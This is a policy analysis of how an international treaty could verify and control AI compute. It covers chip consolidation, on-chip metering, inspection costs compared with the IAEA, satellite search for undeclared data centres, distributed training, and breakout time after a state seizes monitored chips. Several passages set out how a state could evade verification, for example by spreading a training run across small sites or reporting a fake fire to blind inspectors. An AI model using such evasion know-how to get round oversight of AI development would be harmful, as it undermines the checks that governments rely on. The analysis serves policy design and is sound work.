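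Better algorithms would also make a 16-chip threshold less effective over time. By one estimate, the FLOP needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year and below one chip after three to give the same protection. This is why the draft pairs consolidation with a ban on research into more efficient training, probably its most controversial provision. Without that ban, consolidating every cluster above 16 chips would work for a year or two at most.

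### International sites and a single facility

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would let frontier development continue under one institution. States would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), which would gather most frontier compute in one or very few sites. It would begin with the largest existing training centres and merge them over time. AI research outside its facilities could not use more than a set amount of compute, and that limit would fall as algorithms improved.

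The sites would be far from cities, so that other states could attack them as a last resort without killing many people. Scher and colleagues considered a similar siting rule but left it out. They expect that states could shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, and they point out that many data centres are already near cities.

At first, states would use AI systems that the IOCCR had developed, for approved purposes and on chips that it tracked. As the situation stabilised, they would regain control of a growing share of the compute, under quotas based on population and need. The reasoning is that the most populous countries would never accept a permanent arrangement that gave them less compute per person.

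Quotas of this kind would change the balance far more than the share caps discussed earlier. Quotas based on population alone would give the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, 0.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the earlier example, instead of 14.4 million. India would receive about 3.6 million and China about 3.4 million. Taking "need" into account could change these figures greatly, and states would surely fight over its definition. Because the quotas apply to the use of chips rather than their location, all the chips could be in one country while a hundred governments held shares in them.

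The institution is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries, some of them recent enemies, under a common authority. It began work in the summer of 1952, about 27 months after France proposed it. That is quick for diplomacy, but if quarterly sales of compute kept doubling every nine months, they would grow eightfold in that time. The strategy also relies on threatened states pressuring the United States and China to join, and its author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

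The idea of a single institution goes back to the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which the AI company Conjecture promoted in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) MAGIC's members would have banned advanced AI development everywhere else in the world, giving it a monopoly. The 2026 strategy keeps this monopoly but adds ways for states to regain compute and for member states to halt the institution's work.

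*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on deterrence between AI powers, describes a "CERN for AI" as a variant of monopoly that has drawn less interest from policymakers. This would be a joint project, named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. The paper compares it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected.

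An alliance could also consolidate without its rivals. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out the largest training runs. This would reduce the number of frontier projects within the alliance. But China would have no inspectors there, so the project would not reassure China, the state most worried about it.

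### The argument for gathering chips

Anyone who wants to gather chips, and not just register them, relies on three premises:

1. Inspectors can tell what chips are doing only if they can physically get to them.
2. Inspectors can watch the same number of chips more cheaply in a few places than in many.
3. No chip can yet report its own use from a distance in a way that a suspicious government would trust.

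Scher and colleagues argue for physical access with the example of an owner who never installs the firmware update (a change to a device's built-in software) that switches monitoring on. Inspectors who do not know where the chips are cannot do anything about it. The example shows that inspectors need an address and a right to enter, but not that anybody has to move the chips.

Most proposals for AI agreements would record where chips are without consolidating them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only the MIRI draft gathers chips into monitored facilities. Four of the eight are studies of verification methods without a full set of treaty limits, so leaving out consolidation does not imply opposition to it. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt consolidation in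 the regime they analyse, partly because an operator can then cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point.

Inspectors could also put their equipment at the edge of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to record fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides trust. Somebody still has to install and guard this equipment, which is easier at 50 sites than at 5,000, so this objection makes the argument for consolidation depend more on the premise about cost.

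A million H100-equivalents would occupy 10,000 sites in clusters of 100, but only 100 sites in clusters of 10,000. Consolidation therefore makes a state's declared chips easier to monitor, but it does nothing about undeclared ones. Inspectors would still have to find a small undeclared cluster before its owner could move it, and finding it may be harder than inspecting it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about checks on chip use, which apply only to monitored chips and cannot rule out training in secret data centres.

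Gathering chips in a few large sites also makes them easier to disable. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage if a party keeps violating the agreement, and a version of their notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the word "destroy". Consolidation would also help a government that wanted to control its own citizens' access to AI. Scher and colleagues concede that centralised infrastructure could serve authoritarian abuse, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That is a reason to prefer consolidation to no agreement, but not to prefer it to registering and inspecting chips where they are, which would provide much of the protection with less of the danger.

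### How far remote monitoring had come by late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that consolidation "might not be strictly necessary" if parties could monitor chips in other ways. In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that chips able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by November 2025, so they restarted the count from then. They hoped that owners could then retrofit existing chips in another one to two years. On those estimates, states could stop relying on consolidation between late 2028 and late 2032.

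A survey published five months later was less hopeful. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. The most important is on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own operations and stops when it has used up its licence. Ansari described three ways to build it:

- Designers could scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up under 1% of an H100, but they would lie exposed on its surface.
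- They could seal the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. This is easier to protect, but an attacker would have a single target, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.
- They could adapt the counters that H100s already contain. This would be cheapest and weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging and owners can reach them through the firmware.

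None of these had a working prototype. Ansari repeated the estimate of 18 months to four years for development and added four years for the new chips to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, that would happen between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari's and MIRI's dates both rest on the work of Aarne and colleagues, so they are not independent. They differ mainly because MIRI expects owners to retrofit old chips, while Ansari assumes new chips will replace them.

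Ansari also argued that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces, like a broken seal at a nuclear plant. That lower standard would bring the date forward, but inspectors would have to visit the chips to look for the traces.

In tests at cooperating cloud data centres, software classifiers that look at power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work, and a treaty would have to expect such users.

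Most of the progress in 2026 was on verifying where chips are. Servers at known places send a chip a challenge and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary in favour of requiring them.

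In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly doubted that the US chip industry could track chips at scale. It called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could implement the rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

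The Chip Security Act would also do less for a treaty than its name suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers chips that are exported or change hands abroad, but not those that stay in the United States. It lists several acceptable mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose audits alone, and that customers who expect an audit have time to move chips. In November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

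By late 2026 engineers could show roughly where a cooperating chip was, but could not prove to a rival government what it was computing. Location checks would help states keep a chip registry accurate, even if every chip stayed in place. They would not replace the inspectors in MIRI's plan, who would check whether a data centre is running an old model or training a new one.

Even good metering would not cover chips sold before it was introduced. If the world's stock kept doubling every nine months, 20 million such chips would be only about 2.5% of the total four years later, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the stock. Unless owners could retrofit those chips, states would have to keep them in monitored buildings or destroy them.

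## What verification costs, and what the number of sites changes

States that keep their AI chips in monitored buildings have to pay for the monitoring. Part of the cost comes with each declared site, which needs cameras, an office, secure communications and enough inspectors to have somebody there day and night. Another part comes with each chip, because inspectors must record it, check that it is still there and find out what it is computing. The last part is the search for sites that no state has declared. If the parties declare *N* sites holding *C* chips, the yearly cost of verification is

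*V* = *aN* + *bC* + *S*(*m*)

where *a* is the cost per site, *b* the cost per chip, and *S*(*m*) the cost of a search that can find any undeclared site of size *m* or larger. Consolidation reduces *N*. It leaves *C* unchanged unless the parties also scrap chips, and it has little effect on the search, which gets more expensive as *m* shrinks. The regime's limits on training determine *m*, because a forbidden run that needs less compute fits in a smaller site.

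In their study of July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten also divide the task in three, but slightly differently. A regime has to stop declared sites from doing forbidden work, bring every newly made chip into a declared site, and find the existing chips outside its control. For each task, they looked for the size of violation below which the known methods stop working, and they concluded that the search for hidden chips fails first as violations get smaller. Inspectors monitor declared chips one by one, so lowering the limit on training makes enforcement more expensive but doesn't defeat the method. New chips are easy to follow from the source, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

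The analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which would probably account for much of the cost.

### Inspectors for 20 million chips

A world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the same round figure as before, draws 20 gigawatts at about one kilowatt each, including cooling. That is 20 sites of one gigawatt, 200 sites of 100 megawatts or 2,000 sites of 10 megawatts.

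Suppose every site has ten resident inspectors. Allowing for shifts, leave and illness, it takes about five people to fill one post around the clock, so ten residents are enough to keep two on duty at any time, perhaps one American and one Chinese. The three cases then need 200, 2,000 and 20,000 residents.

That comparison overstates the advantage of large sites. Two people on duty cannot monitor a million chips as closely as they can monitor 10,000, so some of the work must grow with the number of chips. If the regime adds one inspector for every 10,000 chips (an invented ratio, since nobody has run such a regime), it needs another 2,000 people however it arranges the sites.

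| Size of each site | H100-equivalents per site | Sites | Residents, ten per site | Inspectors, one per 10,000 chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 1,000,000 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| 100 megawatts | 100,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 megawatts | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |

Cutting the number of sites from 2,000 to 200 saves 18,000 inspectors. Going from 200 to 20 saves 1,800, and merging the last 20 into one saves 190. A different ratio of inspectors to chips would change the totals but not these savings, which depend only on how many sites close. Nearly all the savings from consolidation therefore come from closing small sites. A 10% share cap, which requires at least ten sites, would maintain balance among states with only 90 more inspectors than a single facility would need.

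Dispersing compute among more states creates its own difficulty, because every additional host must sign an access agreement and keep admitting foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that when fewer states hold AI compute, fewer governments have to take part for verification to work. They had export controls in mind, which keep compute in a few countries without anyone's agreement. Four hosts instead of two would hardly strain a regime, but forty might, even with only one site each.

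The real distribution is also much more uneven than the table's. The largest campuses hold over a million H100-equivalents, while universities and hospitals have clusters of a few dozen chips. A treaty that covered everything above 16 chips would include too many small sites to station resident inspectors at them, so MIRI's draft moves those chips instead.

### What the nuclear inspectorate does with 350 people

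The closest existing inspectorate belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs checks, called safeguards, on whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verifications in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller locations that hold nuclear material. In 2023 it had 848 safeguards staff, with €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions. Most of the staff are analysts, technicians and support staff. The IAEA has about 350 inspectors, according to an article on the German technology news site Heise, *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

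Compared with the IAEA's inspectorate, 200 resident inspectors at 20 sites would be a modest undertaking. The fuller estimate of 2,200 inspectors is about six times the size of that inspectorate, and the 22,000 needed for 2,000 sites is more than sixty times its size.

The regime would probably be affordable. The IAEA's 2023 spending came to about €540,000 per inspector, including laboratories, equipment and support staff. At that rate the regime would cost about €1.2 billion a year with 20 sites, €2.2 billion with 200 and €12 billion with 2,000. At 2025 prices, 20 million H100s would cost roughly $600 billion, so even the 2,000-site regime would cost only about 2% of that each year. AI companies could afford this, but governments have been stingy with the IAEA. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, out of an operating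 budget of €436.1 million. Member states froze the total at its 2025 level and refused the 3.8% increase the agency had requested to keep up with prices, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing.

Recruitment would be harder. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course. Eleven finished it in the year to June 2025 and another eleven started in March 2025, according to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). At 22 graduates a year, training 2,200 inspectors would take a century. The IAEA is replacing inspectors who leave, so its pace is a poor guide to a crash programme. But a six-month course would still run past MIRI's 120-day deadline for consolidating chips, so the first inspectors would have to come from the parties' own laboratories, intelligence agencies and cloud companies.

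### Visits or permanent presence

The IAEA manages with so few people because it does not keep ten of them at every site. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about ten days for each of the 1,367 facilities and locations on the agency's list that year. Between visits the agency relies on seals and 1,376 surveillance cameras, and it receives data remotely from 165 facilities, which saves inspectors trips. By mid-2025 the IAEA had about 55,600 registered pieces of equipment, bought for more than €259 million, and was using software to review camera footage at some plants in Canada.

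If 2,000 chip sites each needed only ten days of inspection a year, the fieldwork would total 20,000 days and require roughly 500 IAEA inspectors. Keeping inspectors permanently at the same sites would require 20,000 of them. The choice between periodic visits and resident inspectors therefore affects the cost more than a tenfold change in the number of sites.

Which one a regime needs depends on how fast a site could break the rules. The IAEA reasons this way about nuclear material. Its analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible path to a weapon, put the path in a band (two years or less, two to five years, or longer), and assign more frequent checks to the shorter ones. Here is the same exercise for chips, assuming that a site runs at a third of its rated speed on 16-bit numbers:

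| Size of site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 50 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 100 megawatts | 8 hours | 5 weeks |
| 10 megawatts | 3.5 days | 50 weeks |

If the regime bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, quarterly inspections would catch a 10-megawatt site long before it finished one. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors on that schedule would arrive weeks too late at a site of any of these sizes. Strict limits require resident inspectors or trusted monitoring equipment at every site, so each extra site adds to the cost. Under looser limits, small sites need only visits while the largest need permanent staff, so closing small sites would save much less money than the earlier table suggests.

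All of these figures assume the host lets inspectors in. Because Iran would not cooperate, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, as the EU (2026) noted in its response to the agency's annual safeguards report. More inspectors would not have helped. In the chip example, a host that barred inspectors from one gigawatt site would leave 5% of the world's AI compute uninspected, compared with 0.05% for one 10-megawatt site.

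### Finding sites that nobody declared

The IAEA's results show how much harder it is to rule out undeclared activity than to check declared material. For 2023, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 states. For another 107 states, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. Two years later, the first group had grown to 75 states by the EU's account, and the agency was still evaluating 63 states that had accepted the stricter inspections required for the broader conclusion.

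Searchers can look for a data centre through documents and people, such as sales records, building permits and whistleblowers, or through physical signs, such as cooling equipment and electricity use. Epoch AI combined public documents with satellite images to catalogue the largest AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million.

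That figure reflects Epoch's narrow search, which targeted only the largest sites and used only public sources. Owners are much easier to trace than locations. Epoch attributed 15.7 million of the same chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it assigned 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A state with inspection rights could do better than Epoch, because it could ask the owners of the 15.7 million chips where the chips are.

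Satellites can reliably detect data centres down to a certain size. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large water-cooled equipment to remove the heat, which looks out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Joshua Clymer trained a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. In his sample it found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 megawatts as the point where detection starts to fail, but acknowledge that this threshold rests on Clymer's analysis alone and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide.

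| Size of site | Power | Data centres at least this large worldwide | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Reliable |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Weak, as the cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | Practically none |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who think their figure for sites above 10 megawatts is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. They cover data centres of every kind, since an outsider cannot tell from a roof or an electricity bill whether the machines inside are AI chips. A search of electricity records would also turn up other businesses that draw steady power all day. In the United States alone, officials have identified 137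 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. Ansari found no published estimate of how often a search by power use would raise a false alarm.

Inspectors would have to visit these candidates to rule them out. If two inspectors spent three days at each site, checking every data centre above 10 megawatts would take between 2,000 and 8,000 days, at most a little over half of the IAEA's yearly fieldwork. Checking every one above 0.1 megawatts would take between 60,000 and 180,000 days, or four to thirteen times the IAEA's yearly total. These figures exclude the millions of ordinary commercial buildings with a similar electricity load.

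The treaty's limits decide which row applies. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and license those above 10¹⁷, while Anthony Aguirre would set both thresholds ten times higher. In H100s working on 16-bit numbers, the bans start at about 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and the licensing rules at about 100 and 1,000. Satellites are reliable only for sites as large as those covered by the bans. A regime could therefore enforce either ban against undeclared sites with some confidence, but it would depend on honest declarations and informants to enforce the licensing rules. MIRI's 16-chip limit would be even harder to enforce.

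Consolidation helps with this search in one respect. If the parties agree to keep all large groups of AI chips at 20 listed sites, a large group found anywhere else is a violation, and inspectors do not have to prove what it was computing. Consolidation also simplifies the audit that Scher and Thiergart prefer to searching for buildings. They would physically count the chips at declared sites, track each new chip from the factory, and compare the totals. Their reasons are that secret data centres may be hard to find, that the supply chain is narrow, and that several data centres may soon work as one. Counting chips and installing cameras require no new technology, so both could begin at once.

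Such an audit would also limit how long the search goes on. If every new chip enters a declared site, inspectors only have to look for chips sold before the agreement, and that stock can only shrink as they find them and old chips fail. But governments would have to start tracking chips before they signed, because any sold during the negotiations would add to the stock.

### Training spread over several data centres

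The case for watching only large sites depends on large training runs needing such sites. Developers prefer a single site because chips have to exchange results constantly. The simplest way to spread a run across sites is to have each data centre train a full copy of the model on different data. After every step, the sites average their corrections to the model and apply the average to every copy.

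Training one model across distant sites is difficult because of the amount of data they must exchange. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes for each correction, every exchange involves two terabytes. At 25 gigabits per second, the link speed in MIRI's definition of a cluster, that takes about 11 minutes. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange data after every step, the chips spend over 98% of their time waiting. Developers can reduce this to about 6% by letting each site train alone for a thousand steps between exchanges. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of compute. The size of that loss at frontier scale is the key question, because it is the main remaining penalty for training across distant sites.

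By a rough calculation, one site with 5,000 H100s running at a third of their rated speed needs almost two years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Twenty such sites working together without loss need five weeks, the same as a single campus of 100,000 chips. If spreading the run across sites wastes half the compute, they need ten weeks, and the extra five weeks would hardly deter a state prepared to break a treaty. The loss would have to be larger than that to protect a regime.

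Scher and Thiergart chose 5,000 chips as their example of a site that inspectors may need to monitor for this reason. They expected companies to keep using a few large data centres as long as large runs were legal, but thought a state breaking a ban would be more likely to spread its run out. A site of that size draws about 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably find. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, progress in distributed training therefore lowers *m* from a size that inspectors can see to one that they often cannot. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, *m* changes much less, because 5,000 chips can reach that total in a week without other sites.

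Spreading out training also makes declared sites harder to check. According to Ansari, software that recognises training becomes less accurate when a run is divided among several cloud providers, because each provider sees only its own part. Inspectors would have to combine records from all the providers, and rival states may be reluctant to share them.

At declared sites, inspectors could limit the connections instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up so little space. If 128 chips produced 10,000 words a second, they would send out about half a megabit per second. A connection limited to 10 megabits per second would easily carry that, but would take more than 18 days to complete a single exchange of two terabytes. Developers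 would find ways to compress the exchange, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit over time. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the owner's code.

Limits on the connections between groups of chips work only where inspectors can see the cables, so they are cheaper to enforce when there are fewer sites. They would also restrict a gigawatt campus to the training a small site could do, since a million chips in isolated groups of 128 cannot train a frontier model together. Without such limits, a campus of that size could train one without linking to other sites.

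### Secrets, diversion and military bases

One objection to consolidation is that inspectors at a few large sites learn more secrets. If the world's AI compute were split evenly among 20 one-gigawatt campuses, a resident inspector at one of them would work next to 5% of it, perhaps including compute used by several competing developers. An inspector at a 10-megawatt site would work next to 0.05%. A single spy could therefore do far more damage at a campus.

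The expected loss depends partly on the chance that a particular secret leaks, which depends on how many people have access to it. With ten residents per site, ten people have access whether compute is consolidated or dispersed, so consolidation makes leaks rarer but larger. But if the regime also adds inspectors in proportion to the chips, the gigawatt campus has 110 inspectors and the 10-megawatt site has 11, so a secret visible to every inspector at its site has ten times as many potential leakers on the campus. Dividing the campus into separately staffed halls would remove most of that difference.

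The regime can also reduce what inspectors need to see. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both sides trust, where a verifier reruns a sample of the declared work and compares the results, so on-site inspectors don't need to study the code. No such facility exists, and it would be difficult to build one that Washington and Beijing both consider secure. Until then, physical access has to make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart say of verification generally. More access exposes more secrets, so the objection is strongest in a regime's first years, when consolidation is also most useful.

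Another objection is that a violation is easier to miss at a very large site. If inspectors can account for 99% of the work at a gigawatt campus, the other 1% is equivalent to 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half days. At a 10-megawatt site, the same 1% is 100 chips, which would need almost a year. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with large stocks. At the end of 2023 the IAEA was monitoring 235,939 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb. That averages more than 170 per facility or location, so a 1% error at an average one would exceed a bomb's worth.

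Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they come in whole numbers and carry serial numbers, so inspectors at a large campus should notice missing ones. A 1% error is more plausible when inspectors judge what the chips compute. The remedy is to use more inspectors and take more measurements per chip at large sites, though inspectors and measurements are already the larger part of the cost in the 20-site example. Scattering the chips would not remove the problem, because a state could leave 1% of the computing unexplained at each of a hundred small sites and, if distributed training works well enough, use all of it for one run.

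Military bases are the worst place for a declared site, however many sites there are. Inspectors who enter a base to look at chips may also see unrelated radar, aircraft or communications equipment, so the host has a legitimate reason to restrict them. Other parties could not tell whether the host was protecting the radar or a forbidden training run. States should therefore agree not to put AI data centres in military facilities before they build, since moving a gigawatt campus afterwards would cost billions. Defence ministries would lose some control over their computing. They could keep small clusters below the treaty's threshold, but if that threshold is 16 chips, the exemption will be of little use to them.

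## Seizure by a host state, and what spreading sites does about it

Seizure means that a host state takes control of compute on its territory in breach of the agreement. Inspectors can report the breach, but they cannot stop soldiers from occupying a data centre. The state may not need soldiers, because the people who run the site live under its laws and a court order could be enough. Either way, the other parties lose their say over what the chips compute.

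### Seizure, theft, expropriation and attack

A state that steals a model copies its weights and leaves the chips where they are. The owner keeps the original and may never notice the theft, but the thief needs its own compute to run the copy. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), RAND, a US research organisation, found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Dispersal probably makes theft easier, because a model run by five hosts can be stolen from any of them.

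Governments can also take property lawfully. A host could buy out the owner of a data centre without breaking the agreement, as long as it let the inspectors carry on. Sending the inspectors home would be seizure, even if the owner kept the site.

Unlike a seizure, in which the host state breaks the agreement, an attack from outside makes the host a victim and destroys compute without giving the attacker any. Iran has warned that it considers US companies in the Gulf, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, to be military targets, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026).

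### The strategic balance of 1946

The oldest argument for dispersal concerns atomic plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written in 1946 by a group of consultants to the US State Department, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own and run every plant that could make material for bombs, and leave safer work, such as research with small reactors, to states and companies.

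The consultants accepted that the Authority or the United Nations might one day collapse, or that a state might suddenly seize the plants on its soil. They wanted the Authority's charter to fix where the plants would go, to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. At the time the main plants were all in the United States, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and other countries had only American good intentions to rely on. The plan would allocate plants among countries on security grounds. Each host could then choose the site that suited its economy and use the electricity.

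The argument has five premises, the last of which the consultants left mostly unstated:

1. No guard can hold a plant against the state that surrounds it.
2. Other states learn of a seizure at once.
3. Those states have similar plants on their own territory.
4. The seizer needs more time to gain a decisive weapon than the others need to respond.
5. A small head start does not decide the outcome.

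If all five hold, a state gains little by seizing its plants and has little reason to try.

Guards could not hold a data centre against the American or Chinese army, just as they could not have held Oak Ridge. A foreign garrison might deter seizure by a smaller host, such as the United Arab Emirates, because several other states would be strong enough to take the campus back. The host's weakness would also make it easier for a powerful neighbour to coerce.

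Other states would notice an open seizure of a monitored campus almost immediately, because the cameras would go dark and the inspectors would stop answering. The consultants thought it vital that danger signals be "clear, simple, and vivid", but a careful host could avoid giving such a signal by reporting a fire or a cyberattack, clearing the building for a day and using the chips in the meantime. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 2 million H100-equivalents perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a day. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance to treat any loss of monitoring as a seizure unless they could confirm that the chips were off. MIRI's draft comes close to this by requiring chips to be powered off whenever inspectors cannot verify their use.

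Giving each host a similar AI plant is difficult because a state that seized one would have more than chips. To match it, the other hosts would also need engineers, training code, data and a copy of the latest model. An international body could keep all of this at every site, but it would then have more copies to guard against theft. If it kept the latest model at only one site, that site's host could take a lead that would not show up in a comparison of chip counts.

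The balance would also take years to build. The consultants reassured American readers that plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country in a favourable position. Other governments had less reason to be reassured. Compute has the same problem today, since by Epoch AI's latest shares the United States would start with 72% of the total, measured in H100-equivalents, and China with 10%. Until sites elsewhere were ready, one state could seize most of the world's compute and the others could not match it.

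### Breakout time for 10 million chips

The consultants estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough atomic weapons to affect a war. The equivalent for AI is breakout time, which is how long a state that breaks the agreement needs to complete a forbidden training run. If the run takes *W* FLOP and the state has *n* chips that each do *r* useful FLOP per second, then

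*T* = *W* / (*n* × *r*)

At the half of rated 8-bit speed that Scher and colleagues assume, *r* is about 10¹⁵ for an H100. Suppose the parties have 10 million H100-equivalents between them, half the round world total used earlier, and share them equally among five hosts. A host that seizes its site has 2 million:

2,000,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

10²⁷ ÷ (2 × 10²¹) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

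| Equal hosts | Chips one host can seize | Chips left to the others | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | None | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 2 | 5 million | 5 million | 6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 5 | 2 million | 8 million | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| 10 | 1 million | 9 million | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 20 | 500,000 | 9.5 million | 2.3 days | 23 days |

These times assume the host has its code and data ready. With the slower chips assumed in the earlier table of site sizes (a third of rated speed on 16-bit numbers), they would triple, to about 17 days for one of five hosts.

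Dispersal makes the biggest difference to how many chips the other states have left after a seizure. If a single host seizes everything, they have none, and chipmakers would need nine months to replace the loss if the stock doubles every nine months. If one of five hosts seizes its site, the other four have 8 million chips. Working together with no loss of efficiency, they could finish the same run in 35 hours, so they could start up to four days after the host that seized its site and still finish first.

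That requires them to train one model across four countries, which is difficult because the links between distant sites are slow. If they cannot, each needs 5.8 days, like the seizer, and stays behind by however long its government hesitated. They would also have to agree within days to suspend their own limits. They could prepare by keeping code and data ready for such a run, but that would shorten the breakout time of any host that later decided to cheat.

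Equal shares also protect less if hosts act together. Two of the five would have 4 million chips against the others' 6 million, and three would have a majority of the chips.

More hosts mean more opportunities for a seizure. If every host had a 1% chance of seizing its site in a given year, the chance of at least one seizure would be 1% with one host and nearly 5% with five. The expected loss would be 100,000 chips a year in both cases. But the chance per host would probably be lower with five, because each would gain only a fifth of the compute and the other four would together hold four times as much.

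### Why a share cap buys little time

A cap on each host's share of compute preserves other states' ability to match a host that seizes its compute, but does little to delay that host. Spreading the compute from one host to twenty lengthens the breakout time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP from about a day to about three weeks. For breakout to take a full year, as the 1946 consultants counted on, a host could have only about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Five such hosts would have a total of 160,000, or 1.6% of the 10 million.

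The consultants' year, too, came from controls on material and plants rather than from geography. They wanted the Authority to keep stockpiles as small as was economical, design plants that were hard to misuse, and "denature" the material, diluting or altering it so that nobody could put it straight into a bomb. For compute, the equivalent of small stockpiles is a limit on total chips. The closest equivalent of denaturing is the proposal to keep chips in small groups with slow links between them, which a host could undo by rewiring the site.

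The delay from a fixed share would also shrink over time. If the stock of chips kept doubling every nine months and the compute needed for the same capability kept falling to a third each year, the six days would become about 18 hours within a year.

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest expansion. They also considered destroying existing chips and closing the supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because it would also end the permitted uses of AI, and because they expect governments to be able to track chips and respond to violations. Their draft therefore accepts a short breakout time and depends on other states acting quickly.

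### What a lead of a few days is worth

The consultants assumed that the number of atomic weapons a state had mattered more than being first by a few weeks. This is less clear for AI. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems able to do AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. A state that was days ahead might then stay ahead and use its lead to sabotage the other sites.

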